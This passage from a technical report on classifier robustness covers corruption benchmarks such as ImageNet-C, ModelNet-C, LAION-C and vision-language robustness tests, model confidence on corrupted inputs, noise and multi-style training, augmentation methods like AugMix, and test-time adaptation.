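$$\rho(h) \ge \max_j\; \mathbb{E}[a_h(x,j)]\; p_j,$$

where *a<sub>h</sub>*(*x*, *j*) is 1 if the model uses attribute *j* for input *x* and 0 if it does not. A model that uses a blood test for 80% of patients, when 30% of blood tests are missing, must rely on a missing value in at least 24% of cases. The true figure can be far above the bound. A linear model that always uses ten attributes, each missing 5% of the time, runs into at least one gap for 40% of its inputs, while the bound gives 5%. The only way down is to use fewer attributes or use them less often, and to lose whatever they contribute.

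Random sensor failures are closer to this unstructured case than missing medical tests are, because doctors choose which tests to order. Where there is structure, the model relies on that structure staying the same. In another example from Stempfle and colleagues, a provider gives everyone over 65 a cognitive test, so a tree can safely use the score in that age group. If the provider later drops the practice to save money, the tree will still need a score that many of those patients no longer have.

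## How much accuracy classifiers lose on corrupted images and point clouds

Researchers measure how much accuracy a classifier loses on noisy photographs by corrupting test images and comparing its accuracy before and after. They can't calculate the loss as in the two-sensor example, because photographs don't follow known formulas the way that example's classes and errors do.

### How a corruption benchmark works

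Most tests of this kind copy the benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, called ImageNet-C after ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 classes from which they built it. The 15 corruptions fall into four families:

- *Noise:* Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise (stray coloured pixels, as bit errors cause)
- *Blur:* poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom
- *Weather:* snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
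- *Digital:* changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each test photograph has 75 corrupted versions, covering 15 types of corruption at five severities each. The corruption varies between photographs where possible. For example, each photograph gets its own pattern of fog.

Hendrycks and Dietterich corrupt only the test images. They discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because the test would then overstate a classifier's robustness to conditions it hasn't met. They provide four other corruptions for use during development, one from each family, such as spatter on the lens.

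Raw error rates are awkward to compare because some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, gets 56.5% of images with altered brightness wrong, and 92.3% of images with impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by AlexNet's errors. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the error rate of classifier *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*, its corruption error is

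$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. The relative corruption error subtracts each model's error rate on clean images, so it measures how much worse the model gets:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

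On images with Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error rate averages 88.6% over the five severities. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, has a corruption error of 80%, so its average error rate is 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9%. On clean images, AlexNet's error rate is 43.5% and ResNet-50's is 23.9%. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is therefore (70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5) = 47.0 / 45.1, or 104%. ResNet-50 makes a fifth fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy images, but noise raises its error rate by slightly more percentage points.

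The first results, from 2019, are now mainly of historical interest:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the lower mean corruption error (mCE) came mostly from better overall accuracy. Converting their figures back into plain error rates supports this. AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% on clean images to about 79% averaged over all 15 corruptions, and ResNet-50's rises from 23.9% to about 61%, increases of 35 and 37 percentage points. But ResNet-50 appears more robust when the loss is measured relative to clean accuracy, because it keeps 51% of that accuracy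 on corrupted images while AlexNet keeps 37%. Someone choosing a classifier for bad conditions should care mostly about the error rate on corrupted images, since a classifier that loses little accuracy can still have a high error rate.

DenseNet-121 was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones. When Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a noise filter to images before classification, ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the filter also removed fine detail from images that had no noise.

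### Missing and stray points

A LiDAR or 3D scanner produces a point cloud, a list of the positions in space where it detected a surface. Ren, Pan and Liu (2022) adapted the ImageNet-C design to point clouds in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions*. Their benchmark, ModelNet-C, applies seven corruptions, each at five severities, to 2,468 computer-drawn test objects from 40 classes. Each object is represented by 1,024 points. Two of the corruptions make the cloud sparser by deleting points, either at random or in whole patches. Two add stray points, either scattered around the object or clumped on its surface. The other three shift the points slightly, rescale the object or turn it by a small angle.

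Real scans have more than seven kinds of corruption, but many of them have the same effect on the data. A scan is missing a patch of points when another object blocks the view, when the object hides its own back, or when the scan is badly cropped.

The score is again a corruption error, but relative to a network called DGCNN. A value of 0.50 means the classifier makes half as many errors as DGCNN on the same corrupted clouds.

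| Model | Clean accuracy | Random points deleted | Patches deleted | Scattered points added | Clumps added | mCE, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 90.7% | 0.50 | 1.07 | 2.98 | 1.59 | 1.42 |
| PointNet++ | 93.0% | 0.64 | 1.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| DGCNN | 92.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CurveNet | 93.8% | 0.71 | 1.02 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| GDANet | 93.4% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

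Of the models compared, PointNet copes best with randomly deleted points and worst with scattered extra ones. A likely reason is that it computes a set of features for each point separately and then keeps only the largest value of each feature. If some points are deleted, another point nearby usually supplies almost the same maximum, but a single stray point in an odd place can supply a new one. A model's tolerance of sparse input is therefore a poor guide to its tolerance of clutter. The models' accuracies on clean data, which all lie within about three percentage points of each other, don't predict either tolerance.

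The ratios compare models with each other but cannot show which corruption is hardest, because DGCNN gets 1.00 on every corruption. Ren and colleagues also found that newer models had levelled off at about 94% clean accuracy while their mCE still varied widely. *PointGL* (2024), which introduced a model with an mCE of 0.77, found that many of the models with the highest clean accuracy were vulnerable to corruption.

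### Objects behind other things

Photographs can also contain clutter that hides part of the object. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tested this with CLIP-type models, which classify a picture by matching it to written descriptions. The experimenters used pictures of 18 vehicle classes and covered more and more of each picture with one of five patterns. Each score summarises a model's accuracy over all levels of cover, scaled to allow for its clean accuracy. The best model, with 81.0% clean accuracy, scored between 77% and 81% when the cover was solid blocks, bars or grids, but 60% under simulated snow and 62% under simulated rain. The patterns ranked in the same order for the other models, though the experimenters ran each test only once.

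Scattered cover does similar harm in real photographs. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) compared models with people on real and artificial occlusion. Overall, the best type of network was only modestly less accurate than people. But the models, especially the older convolutional networks, did much worse than people on objects seen through the holes in a fence or between leaves.

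Accuracy also depends on what the material covering an object looks like. In *OASIC* (2026), vegetation and rubble lowered accuracy more than smoke or a plain grey patch. A grey patch only hides part of the object, but leaves also add edges and textures that the classifier may mistake for evidence of the object's class. Similarly, in the two-sensor example, a plausible wrong reading did far more harm than a missing one.

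### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. On multiple-choice questions it acts as a classifier, because it has to pick one option from a short list. Researchers can corrupt the picture and leave the question unchanged.

The broadest test so far comes from Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*. They ran 11 openly available models under 133 settings, made up of 42 alterations at three severities and seven that are simply on or off. The main results cover nine of the models. On MMBench, a test that depends heavily on seeing the picture, the average loss is small and the worst loss enormous. (The average losses here follow from their figures for each model's mean relative loss.)

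| Model | Clean accuracy | Average loss, 133 settings | Worst loss at lowest severity | Worst loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 1.7 points | 6.1 points | 29.4 points |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 2.1 points | 6.3 points | 33.9 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 2.8 points | 10.7 points | 32.1 points |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 3.5 points | 10.8 points | 30.5 points |

Most settings barely reduce accuracy, but a few reduce it severely. Qwen3-VL-30B loses one or two correct answers in a hundred on average, but about thirty when images are resampled in the worst way tested.

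A corruption's severity is a poor guide to how much accuracy a classifier loses. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. The mildest setting of that blur sometimes lowered accuracy more than the stronger ones. Averaging over severities, as mean corruption error (mCE) does, can also hide a very high error rate at one level. A classifier with 30% errors at all five levels gets the same corruption error as one with 15% at four levels and 90% at the fifth.

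Saxena and colleagues think these models are fragile because they cut pictures into small patches, and distortions that move pixels disturb the patches more than changes in colour or light do. The pattern of losses fits this explanation, but they did not test it directly. Some of the losses may not be failures. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points when pictures were turned upside down, 10.1 when their colours were inverted and 6.9 when they were mirrored, but the answers counted as correct were not changed. Mirroring moves an object from the left to the right, which changes the correct answer to a question about its position. This report does not count alterations that change the label as corruptions.

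Small losses can also be misleading, because a model that hardly uses the picture can't lose much when the picture gets worse. On MMMU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge, the models' worst losses were only 6 to 15 points. But removing the picture altogether lowered their scores by just 12 points on average, compared with 47 on MMBench.

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, included commercial models in a smaller test. They corrupted diagrams from chemistry and mathematics questions with blur, low contrast, rotation and cropping at four levels each. Separately, they removed growing strips from one side of the picture. These are the results on the easier of their two chemistry tests:

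| Model | Clean | Average over the four corruptions | Average with strips removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1% | 84.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2% | 84.2% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 80.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 43.6% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 39.4% | 39.4% | 46.9% |

Rehman and Shafique point out that InternVL, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), matched Qwen, with 72 billion. They infer that the way a model links pictures to language may matter more than its size. The right-hand column weakens this argument, because with strips removed, InternVL lost half of its accuracy and Qwen less than a fifth. Saxena and colleagues offer better evidence that size alone doesn't predict robustness. They found that the Qwen models with 4 and 30 billion parameters both had serious losses in 3.8% of settings.

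The BRUCE figures also need some caution. The clean percentages in the table fit a test of only 94 questions, so the gap between 85.1% and 87.2% is two questions. LLaVA's accuracy did not change under any of the four corruptions, probably because it made little use of the images. Claude Opus 4.7 scored ten points higher with part of the image missing than with the whole image, and it got 0% on the harder chemistry test with clean images. Rehman and Shafique argue against an implementation error because repeated runs also gave 0%. But those runs used the same prompts and the same program for reading the answers, so a fault in either would have affected every run.

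### Confidence under corruption

Two models with the same accuracy on corrupted images may differ in how sure they are of their mistakes. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, using the BENCH-C benchmark, in which 13 models answered 849 questions under 19 corruptions at five severities. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer option and compared each answer with the same model's answer for the clean image.

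| Clean image | Corrupted image | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% |

Corruption turned 12.0% of the answers from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 7.2 points, from 52.0% to 44.7%. Many of the newly right answers were probably luck, because a model that drops a wrong answer and picks at random among the other three will be right a third of the time. Sui and colleagues report that mild corruption can even raise accuracy in this way while the probabilities behind the answers get worse. Such increases in accuracy were exceptions, and averaged over all corruptions, each of the 13 models lost between 4.0 and 11.5 points.

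A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the option it chooses. When an answer stayed right, confidence dropped by only about 2 points on average. When a right answer turned wrong, the models were usually still confident. Sui and colleagues measure the mismatch between confidence and correctness, which equals the confidence for a wrong answer and one minus the confidence for a right one. For answers that turned wrong, the mismatch rose by 0.68 on average. Since it can't start below zero, the average confidence in the new, wrong answers was at least 68%. A system that asks a person for help only when confidence falls below 60% would probably miss many of these errors.

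Some models are highly confident whatever the input, so their confidence gives no warning of errors. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, found that a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B was about 99.9% confident on everyday questions about clean images but answered only 55.6% correctly. Erol also tested two models on blurred images, and each lost 3 points of accuracy. With only two models and 100 images, that test is too small to add much.

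### Estimating errors in use

Corruption benchmarks keep the photograph, label and classifier the same and change only the corruption, so any accuracy lost across many images must come from the corruption. But Ren and colleagues note that it is hard to tell what caused an error on a real scan, because real scans combine several corruptions at once and a scanned chair may also differ in style from the chairs in the training set.

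A benchmark contains no information about how often each condition occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average weighted by real-world frequency, but mCE gives all 15 corruptions equal weight. Sui and colleagues chose questions whose answers change easily under corruption, and warn against treating their results as the failure rate in ordinary use.

How often corrupted images occur can matter more than a classifier's robustness score. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images and about 54% of images with artificial fog, averaged over the severities. If 2% of a camera's pictures are foggy, the network's overall error rate is 24.5%, and if 30% are foggy, it is 32.9%, but its mean corruption error (mCE) is 76.7% in both cases. These estimates assume that real fog raises the error rate as much as artificial fog does.

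## What training on degraded examples does and does not fix

The natural remedy for a classifier that misreads foggy pictures is to include foggy pictures in its training data. Augmentation makes this easy, since a program can add fog to pictures that already have labels. In the two-sensor example, retraining recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but the training data had exactly the same noise as the data the classifier received in use. Developers usually have to guess which conditions will occur, so it matters whether training on one condition also helps with others.

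### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Random noise is the simplest thing to add to a training example. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what it does to the function that a network learns. If the noise is small, the result is the same as training on clean inputs with an extra penalty for sensitivity. (Tikhonov regularisation is the general name for penalties on how sharply a function changes.)

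Suppose a network computes outputs *y<sub>k</sub>*(*x*), one for each class *k*, from an input with attributes *x<sub>i</sub>*. Clean training minimises *E*, which is half the average squared difference between the outputs and their targets. The target is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Now add a fresh random number to every attribute each time an example comes up. The numbers average zero, are uncorrelated with each other and have variance η². The argument then runs as follows:

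1. For small noise, the change in an output is roughly the noise in each attribute times the slope of the output in that direction, plus a smaller part that depends on the curvature.
2. Squaring the errors and averaging over the noise removes every term in which a noise value appears only once, because positive and negative values cancel. Two terms proportional to η² are left. One contains the squared slopes, and the other contains the curvature times the remaining error (output minus target).
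3. A flexible network with plenty of data learns to output the average target for each input. The remaining error therefore averages out to almost zero, and the curvature term drops out.

The quantity that training minimises is then

$$\tilde{E} \approx E + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\int \sum_k\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 p(x)\,dx,$$

where *p*(*x*) is the density of the inputs. Each slope says how much an output changes when one attribute changes a little, so noisy training charges the network for reacting strongly to any attribute, and more noise means a higher charge.

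For a linear rule, the slope is the weight, and the formula is exact for noise of any size. In the two-sensor example, adding noise with variance 4 to sensor A alone gives a penalty of 2*w<sub>A</sub>*². Training with squared errors and this penalty gives weights in the ratio 0.24 to 1, the same as retraining on noisy recordings.

Most classifiers today minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error. Cross-entropy penalises a low probability for the right class. Bishop obtained a similar result for cross-entropy, with each squared slope divided by *y<sub>k</sub>*(1 − *y<sub>k</sub>*). If each output is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum, as was usual, this amounts to a penalty on the slope of the sum that is heaviest where the output is near 0.5, so the noise smooths the function most where the network is undecided.

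The result applies to small noise without any pattern, which makes the function flatter close to each training example, equally in all directions. Fog or blur moves a picture a long way in one particular direction, and the derivation does not show that the function is still flat there.

### Speech in several styles

Engineers were training on varied conditions before Bishop's analysis, and with larger changes than his theory allows. In the 1980s the American military wanted speech recognisers for fighter cockpits, where noise and stress change how a pilot talks. Lippmann, Martin and Paul described one approach in *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Their recogniser had to tell apart 35 aircraft words, including easily confused ones such as "go", "no" and "oh". It learned each of nine speakers' voices from five recordings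 of every word.

In normal training, the speaker recorded the word five times in an ordinary voice. In multi-style training, the speaker recorded it once normally, once fast, once clearly, once loudly and once with the pitch of a question.

| Test conditions | Errors, normal training | Errors, multi-style training |
|---|---|---|
| The five styles used in multi-style training | 18.4% | 4.6% |
| Normal speech and six untrained conditions (slow, soft, angry, two distracting tasks, loud noise in headphones) | 20.7% | 9.8% |

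Both versions had the same number of recordings, so the gain came from variety alone. Training on a condition helped more than training on similar conditions, but that helped too. Lippmann and colleagues note that loud speech resembles the speech people produce when they hear noise.

Multi-style training also unexpectedly reduced errors on normal speech. The two versions did about equally well in the first recording session, but the multi-style version did better in later sessions. A voice varies from week to week, and five recordings from one sitting don't capture that variation.

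The recogniser stored a mean and a variance for each acoustic measurement in each part of a word. With multi-style training, measurements that changed from style to style got higher variances, so they counted for less. The 1/σ² weights in the two-sensor example follow the same principle.

Weinstein, Paul and Lippmann (1990), in *Robust Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models*, report that multi-style training lowered the error rate, averaged over ten conditions, from 17.5% to 6.9%. Better acoustic measurements, better variance estimates and a second stage for separating similar words lowered it further, to 1.0%.

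Weinstein and colleagues also tested one speaker in simulated F-16 noise of up to 115 decibels. The recogniser with normal training got much worse, even though the noise-cancelling microphone still delivered speech 23 decibels above the noise. Training on recordings made at several noise levels restored good accuracy. They concluded that most of the lost accuracy was due to the speaker talking louder and more distinctly, and little of it to noise in the signal. If that is right, mixing recorded engine noise into calm speech would have been the wrong augmentation. However, the evidence comes from one person saying 25 words.

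### When training on one distortion doesn't help with another

With images, training on a few varied conditions can fail completely on the ones in between, even though the speech result suggests it would work. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared image networks with people on pictures from 16 classes, where guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, in 82,880 trials over twelve kinds of distortion. Networks trained on ordinary photographs did worse than people on nearly all the distortions.

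Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks from scratch on one distortion each. Every network far outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on, so the networks could handle even strong distortions. On other distortions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and hurt performance in others.

In the most striking failure, a network trained on images with salt-and-pepper noise was close to guessing on images with uniform noise, and vice versa, even though the two look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount from a fixed range to every pixel.

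Training on a wider variety of distortions did not reliably prepare networks for ones they had not seen. One network trained on eight distortions reached high accuracy on all of them, but it scored only 11% to 14% on noise left out of its training. A network trained on that noise scored over 70%. Some networks trained on pairs of distortions improved a little on untrained ones, but they also trained for twice as long, which may explain most of the gain.

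Geirhos and colleagues concluded that augmentation alone may not be enough, because no training set can cover the unlimited number of possible distortions. People recognise objects under distortions they have never seen, so it is possible to do better.

### AugMix, Patch Gaussian and adversarial noise training

Researchers then looked for alterations that would protect a network against corruptions outside its training set. These are three well-known methods:

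- *AugMix* makes several copies of a picture and applies a short random chain of ordinary operations to each, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colours. It blends the copies in random proportions and then blends the result with the original. A dog may end up with a faint second outline and odd colours, but it is still clearly a dog. The full method also penalises the network if its probabilities differ between the clean picture and the altered versions.
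- *Patch Gaussian* picks a square at a random place in the picture and adds Gaussian noise to the pixels inside it. The rest stays clean, so the network meets noise and fine detail in the same picture.
- *Adversarial noise training* uses a second network to generate noise. The generator learns which noise, within a limit on its strength, causes the most mistakes. The classifier then trains on pictures with that noise, and the two take turns. The generator looks for a harmful kind of noise for pictures in general, whereas an adversarial attack looks for the worst change to one particular picture.

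These methods seem to reduce accuracy on clean pictures very little. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, note that improving robustness to corruptions often makes a network slightly better on clean pictures too. A large network probably loses much less clean accuracy from mixed training than the linear rule in the two-sensor example did, because it can often detect that a picture is noisy and treat it differently.

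### How similar the training examples have to be

Mintun and colleagues doubted that excluding ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions from training was enough for a fair test. AugMix does not include motion blur, for example, but it can blend several shifted copies of a picture, and the result closely resembles motion blur. A model could therefore score well because its training data contained near-copies of the test corruptions.

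To examine this they needed a way of measuring how similar two alterations are. Comparing pixels would not do, because noise and blur can produce very different pixels and a similar effect on a classifier. Their method works like this:

1. Train a network on ordinary pictures, and treat the values in its last hidden layer as a description of whatever picture it receives.
2. Apply an alteration *t* to a set of 100 pictures and average the change that it makes to their descriptions. In symbols, with *g* for the description, this is *f*(*t*) = 𝔼[*g*(*t*(*x*)) − *g*(*x*)].
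3. Average *f* over 100 samples of the corruption, which gives one point that represents the corruption.
4. Draw 100,000 alterations from the augmentation method and find the one that lies closest to that point.

The distance in the last step is the minimal sample distance,

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a\in A}\left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[f(c)\right]\right\rVert,$$

where *A* is the set of sampled alterations and *c* is a random sample of the corruption.

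Mintun and colleagues compared the minimal sample distance, which depends only on the closest sample, with a more common measure, the distance between the average augmentation and the average corruption. The minimal sample distance was the better guide to error in networks that they trained with a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. As the share of impulse noise fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the minimal sample distance and the error on impulse noise both stayed low until the share was almost zero.

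They then took nine simple operations, five that change a picture's geometry and four that change its colours, and used each of the 512 possible subsets as an augmentation scheme. They trained a network with each scheme on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes, and compared its error on each of the 15 corruptions with the scheme's distance from that corruption. The rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 when the schemes rank in the same order on both, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.27 for brightness, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.35 for pixelation.

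Specific operations explain much of this pattern. Schemes that included sideways shifts were close to motion blur, and schemes that included solarising, which creates stray bright pixels, were close to impulse noise. Neither operation brought a scheme closer to the other corruption.

This also makes sense of the two kinds of speckle in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues. They look similar to a person, but the network can process them quite differently, and transfer depends on how similar they are to the network.

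#### A small share of similar examples is enough

Training with AugMix normally produces about five million different alterations. Mintun and colleagues trained networks only on fixed subsets of these, varying the size of the subset and how they chose it. About 1,000 randomly chosen alterations worked as well as the full five million. The 100 alterations closest to the test corruptions did only about one percentage point better than full AugMix, while the most distant ones did about five points worse.

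Whether the training data contains anything similar to the corruption therefore matters much more than how often it appears. A developer can add many kinds of alteration to the training data and lose little accuracy on each. Large networks have enough capacity to learn rare cases separately, which the linear rule in the two-sensor example couldn't do.

#### Corruptions unlike the benchmark

If similarity between the training augmentations and the test corruptions explains good scores on ImageNet-C, scores should drop on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. To create such a test set, ImageNet-C-bar, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions from common image filters and noise patterns and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C by a related distance measure. They chose severities so that a network with ordinary training made about as many errors on the new set as on the old one, and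 they fixed the selection procedure before seeing any augmentation method's results.

The table shows average error rates, not divided by AlexNet's errors. AutoAugment is a mix of operations that an automatic search selected for accuracy on clean images. DeepAugment alters images by disturbing the internal signals of a network that processes them.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Gain over ordinary training, old set | Gain, dissimilar set |
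|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian looked equally good on the old benchmark, but on the new one AugMix kept 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth. Methods that alter pictures in many ways generally kept more of their gains than those built around noise, which fits the idea that a broad mix is more likely to contain something close to a new corruption.

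Even the smaller gains depend on a few corruptions. One of the ten, blue-noise speckle, is rather like the impulse noise in ImageNet-C, and Mintun and colleagues suspect that their measure failed there. Adversarial noise training cut the error on it from 68.6% to 35.8%, but raised the error on a checkerboard pattern from 49.4% to 56.9%. Without these two corruptions, the error rate is 57.4% with ordinary training, 57.3% with AutoAugment, 57.2% with Patch Gaussian and 54.3% with AugMix. On inverse sparkles, another of the corruptions, the error rate was 76.7% with ordinary training and 74.3% with the best method.

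The drop could also mean that the new corruptions are harder in some way that the matching missed. Mintun and colleagues found evidence against this when they tested five robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation. Three did better on the new set than on ImageNet-C, one did about the same, and one did slightly worse.

Training on degraded examples can be treated as a second learning problem, in which the alterations made to the training data are the training set and the corruptions used for evaluation are the test set. Seen this way, ImageNet-C has a test set of only 15 examples, one for each corruption, and few people would trust a test that small. A developer who wants to know how a classifier copes with unknown conditions therefore needs to test it on types of degradation that were kept out of training and don't resemble anything in it.

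### Whether very large training sets solve the problem

One of the five networks in that comparison had first trained on a huge collection of loosely labelled photographs. Its error rate on the dissimilar corruptions was 39.2%, against 48.3% for the best augmentation method in the table. It was also a much larger network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but it raises the possibility that training on more data does what augmentation is supposed to do.

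Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a high score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a model trained on LAION can handle unfamiliar conditions, because the model has probably already seen the corruptions in that benchmark. LAION is a family of collections of hundreds of millions or billions of images gathered from the web, which is full of blurred, grainy and badly compressed photographs. The paper offers three pieces of evidence.

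- They searched LAION for the names of the old corruptions and easily found pictures that look like ImageNet-C. This shows that such pictures exist, and says nothing about how common they are. But if a small share of similar examples is enough, as Mintun and colleagues found, they need not be common.
- They built a new benchmark, LAION-C, with six artificial distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. Models that do well on ImageNet-C do much worse on it.
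- They compared the collections using the Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how far apart the average and spread of two sets of image features are. LAION-C was at a distance of about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C at about 40.

The second of these is weak evidence, because Li and colleagues adjusted the distortions until people or a standard model could only guess at the highest level, and a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of their two sets. The distance measure has a similar weakness, since severe damage to a picture also moves its features a long way.

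Of the new distortions, mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles of other photographs with similar colours. The vertical lines distortion redraws it in short coloured strokes. The glitched distortion shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colours. The luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares lighter and darker. The last two cover the picture with geometric shapes or with "stickers", small patches cut from other photographs.

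#### People, models and fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose systems (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and 19 people, who completed a total of 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. Both the models and the people chose among 16 classes, and the people saw each picture for two and a half seconds.

To check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information, the researchers also fine-tuned a large model trained on LAION. They continued its training on a new set of over 336,000 pictures with exactly the six distortions used in the test.

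| Distortion | Best person | Best listed model | Large model before fine-tuning | Same model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |
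| None (clean pictures) | – | – | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Fine-tuning on the exact distortions raised accuracy on all six, by more than 40 points in two cases. Geirhos and colleagues likewise found in 2018 that a network can learn to handle almost any distortion it trains on. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 0.6 points, which is negligible for most purposes, but the error rate on them quadrupled from 0.2% to 0.8%.

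The figures for stickers are uncertain. Li and colleagues also report the accuracy at each of the five strengths, and those figures average 45.4% before fine-tuning and 61.0% after, a much smaller gain than in the table. The two sets of figures also disagree for geometric shapes before fine-tuning, but they roughly match for the other four distortions.

Averaged over the six distortions, the best model scored 67.5%, the best people 55.2%, GPT-4o 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. The figure for the best people is the average of the top human score on each distortion, which favors humans in this comparison. The average person scored 47.0%.

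#### Two readings of the results

The scores suggest that exposure to similar images during training explains much of the progress on ImageNet-C. Most recent models score similarly on ImageNet-C but differ enormously on LAION-C, as one would expect if their training data already included ImageNet-C's kinds of degradation. Li and colleagues did not test this directly by removing the blurred and noisy pictures from a web collection, training a model on the rest and measuring how much worse it did on ImageNet-C.

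The other explanation is that the best models really have become better at handling unexpected inputs. In 2018, people were far ahead of networks on unfamiliar distortions. On LAION-C, the best models match or beat people, although those distortions were almost certainly absent from the training data. Li and colleagues call this finding reassuring.

How reassuring this result is depends on how the models achieve it. At the highest level, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and some models still name it correctly, probably from what remains of the background. A classifier that identifies a boat by the water around it may score well on this test and then fail on a boat in a car park. The models' mistakes overlapped only modestly with people's, and people still did slightly better on the mosaic and glitched pictures.

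Li and colleagues suggest that some models cope with stickers and shapes because their training already included something similar. These models learned by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures, so part of every training example was missing. The evidence is mixed. The larger of two BEiT v2 models, which learned this way, scored 43.8% on stickers, better than any person tested, but 11.8% on geometric shapes, not far above the 6.25% expected from guessing.

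Training on web data has also left gaps. Mild frosted-glass blur seriously reduced the performance of the vision-language models that Saxena and colleagues tested, although that blur has been in ImageNet-C since 2019. A possible explanation is that it shuffles neighbouring pixels, unlike ordinary photographic blur, so the web may contain few images that resemble it.

### Adapting the model to the inputs it receives

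All the methods so far require guessing during training what conditions the model will meet in use. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts the model, without labels, to the degraded inputs once they arrive.

The simplest version changes only the normalisation statistics. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each internal signal and divide the result by a standard deviation. In use, the network normally applies means and standard deviations stored during training. If a corruption shifts or stretches the signals, those stored values no longer match them. Re-estimating the values from the corrupted inputs moves the signals back to roughly the range that the later layers were trained on.

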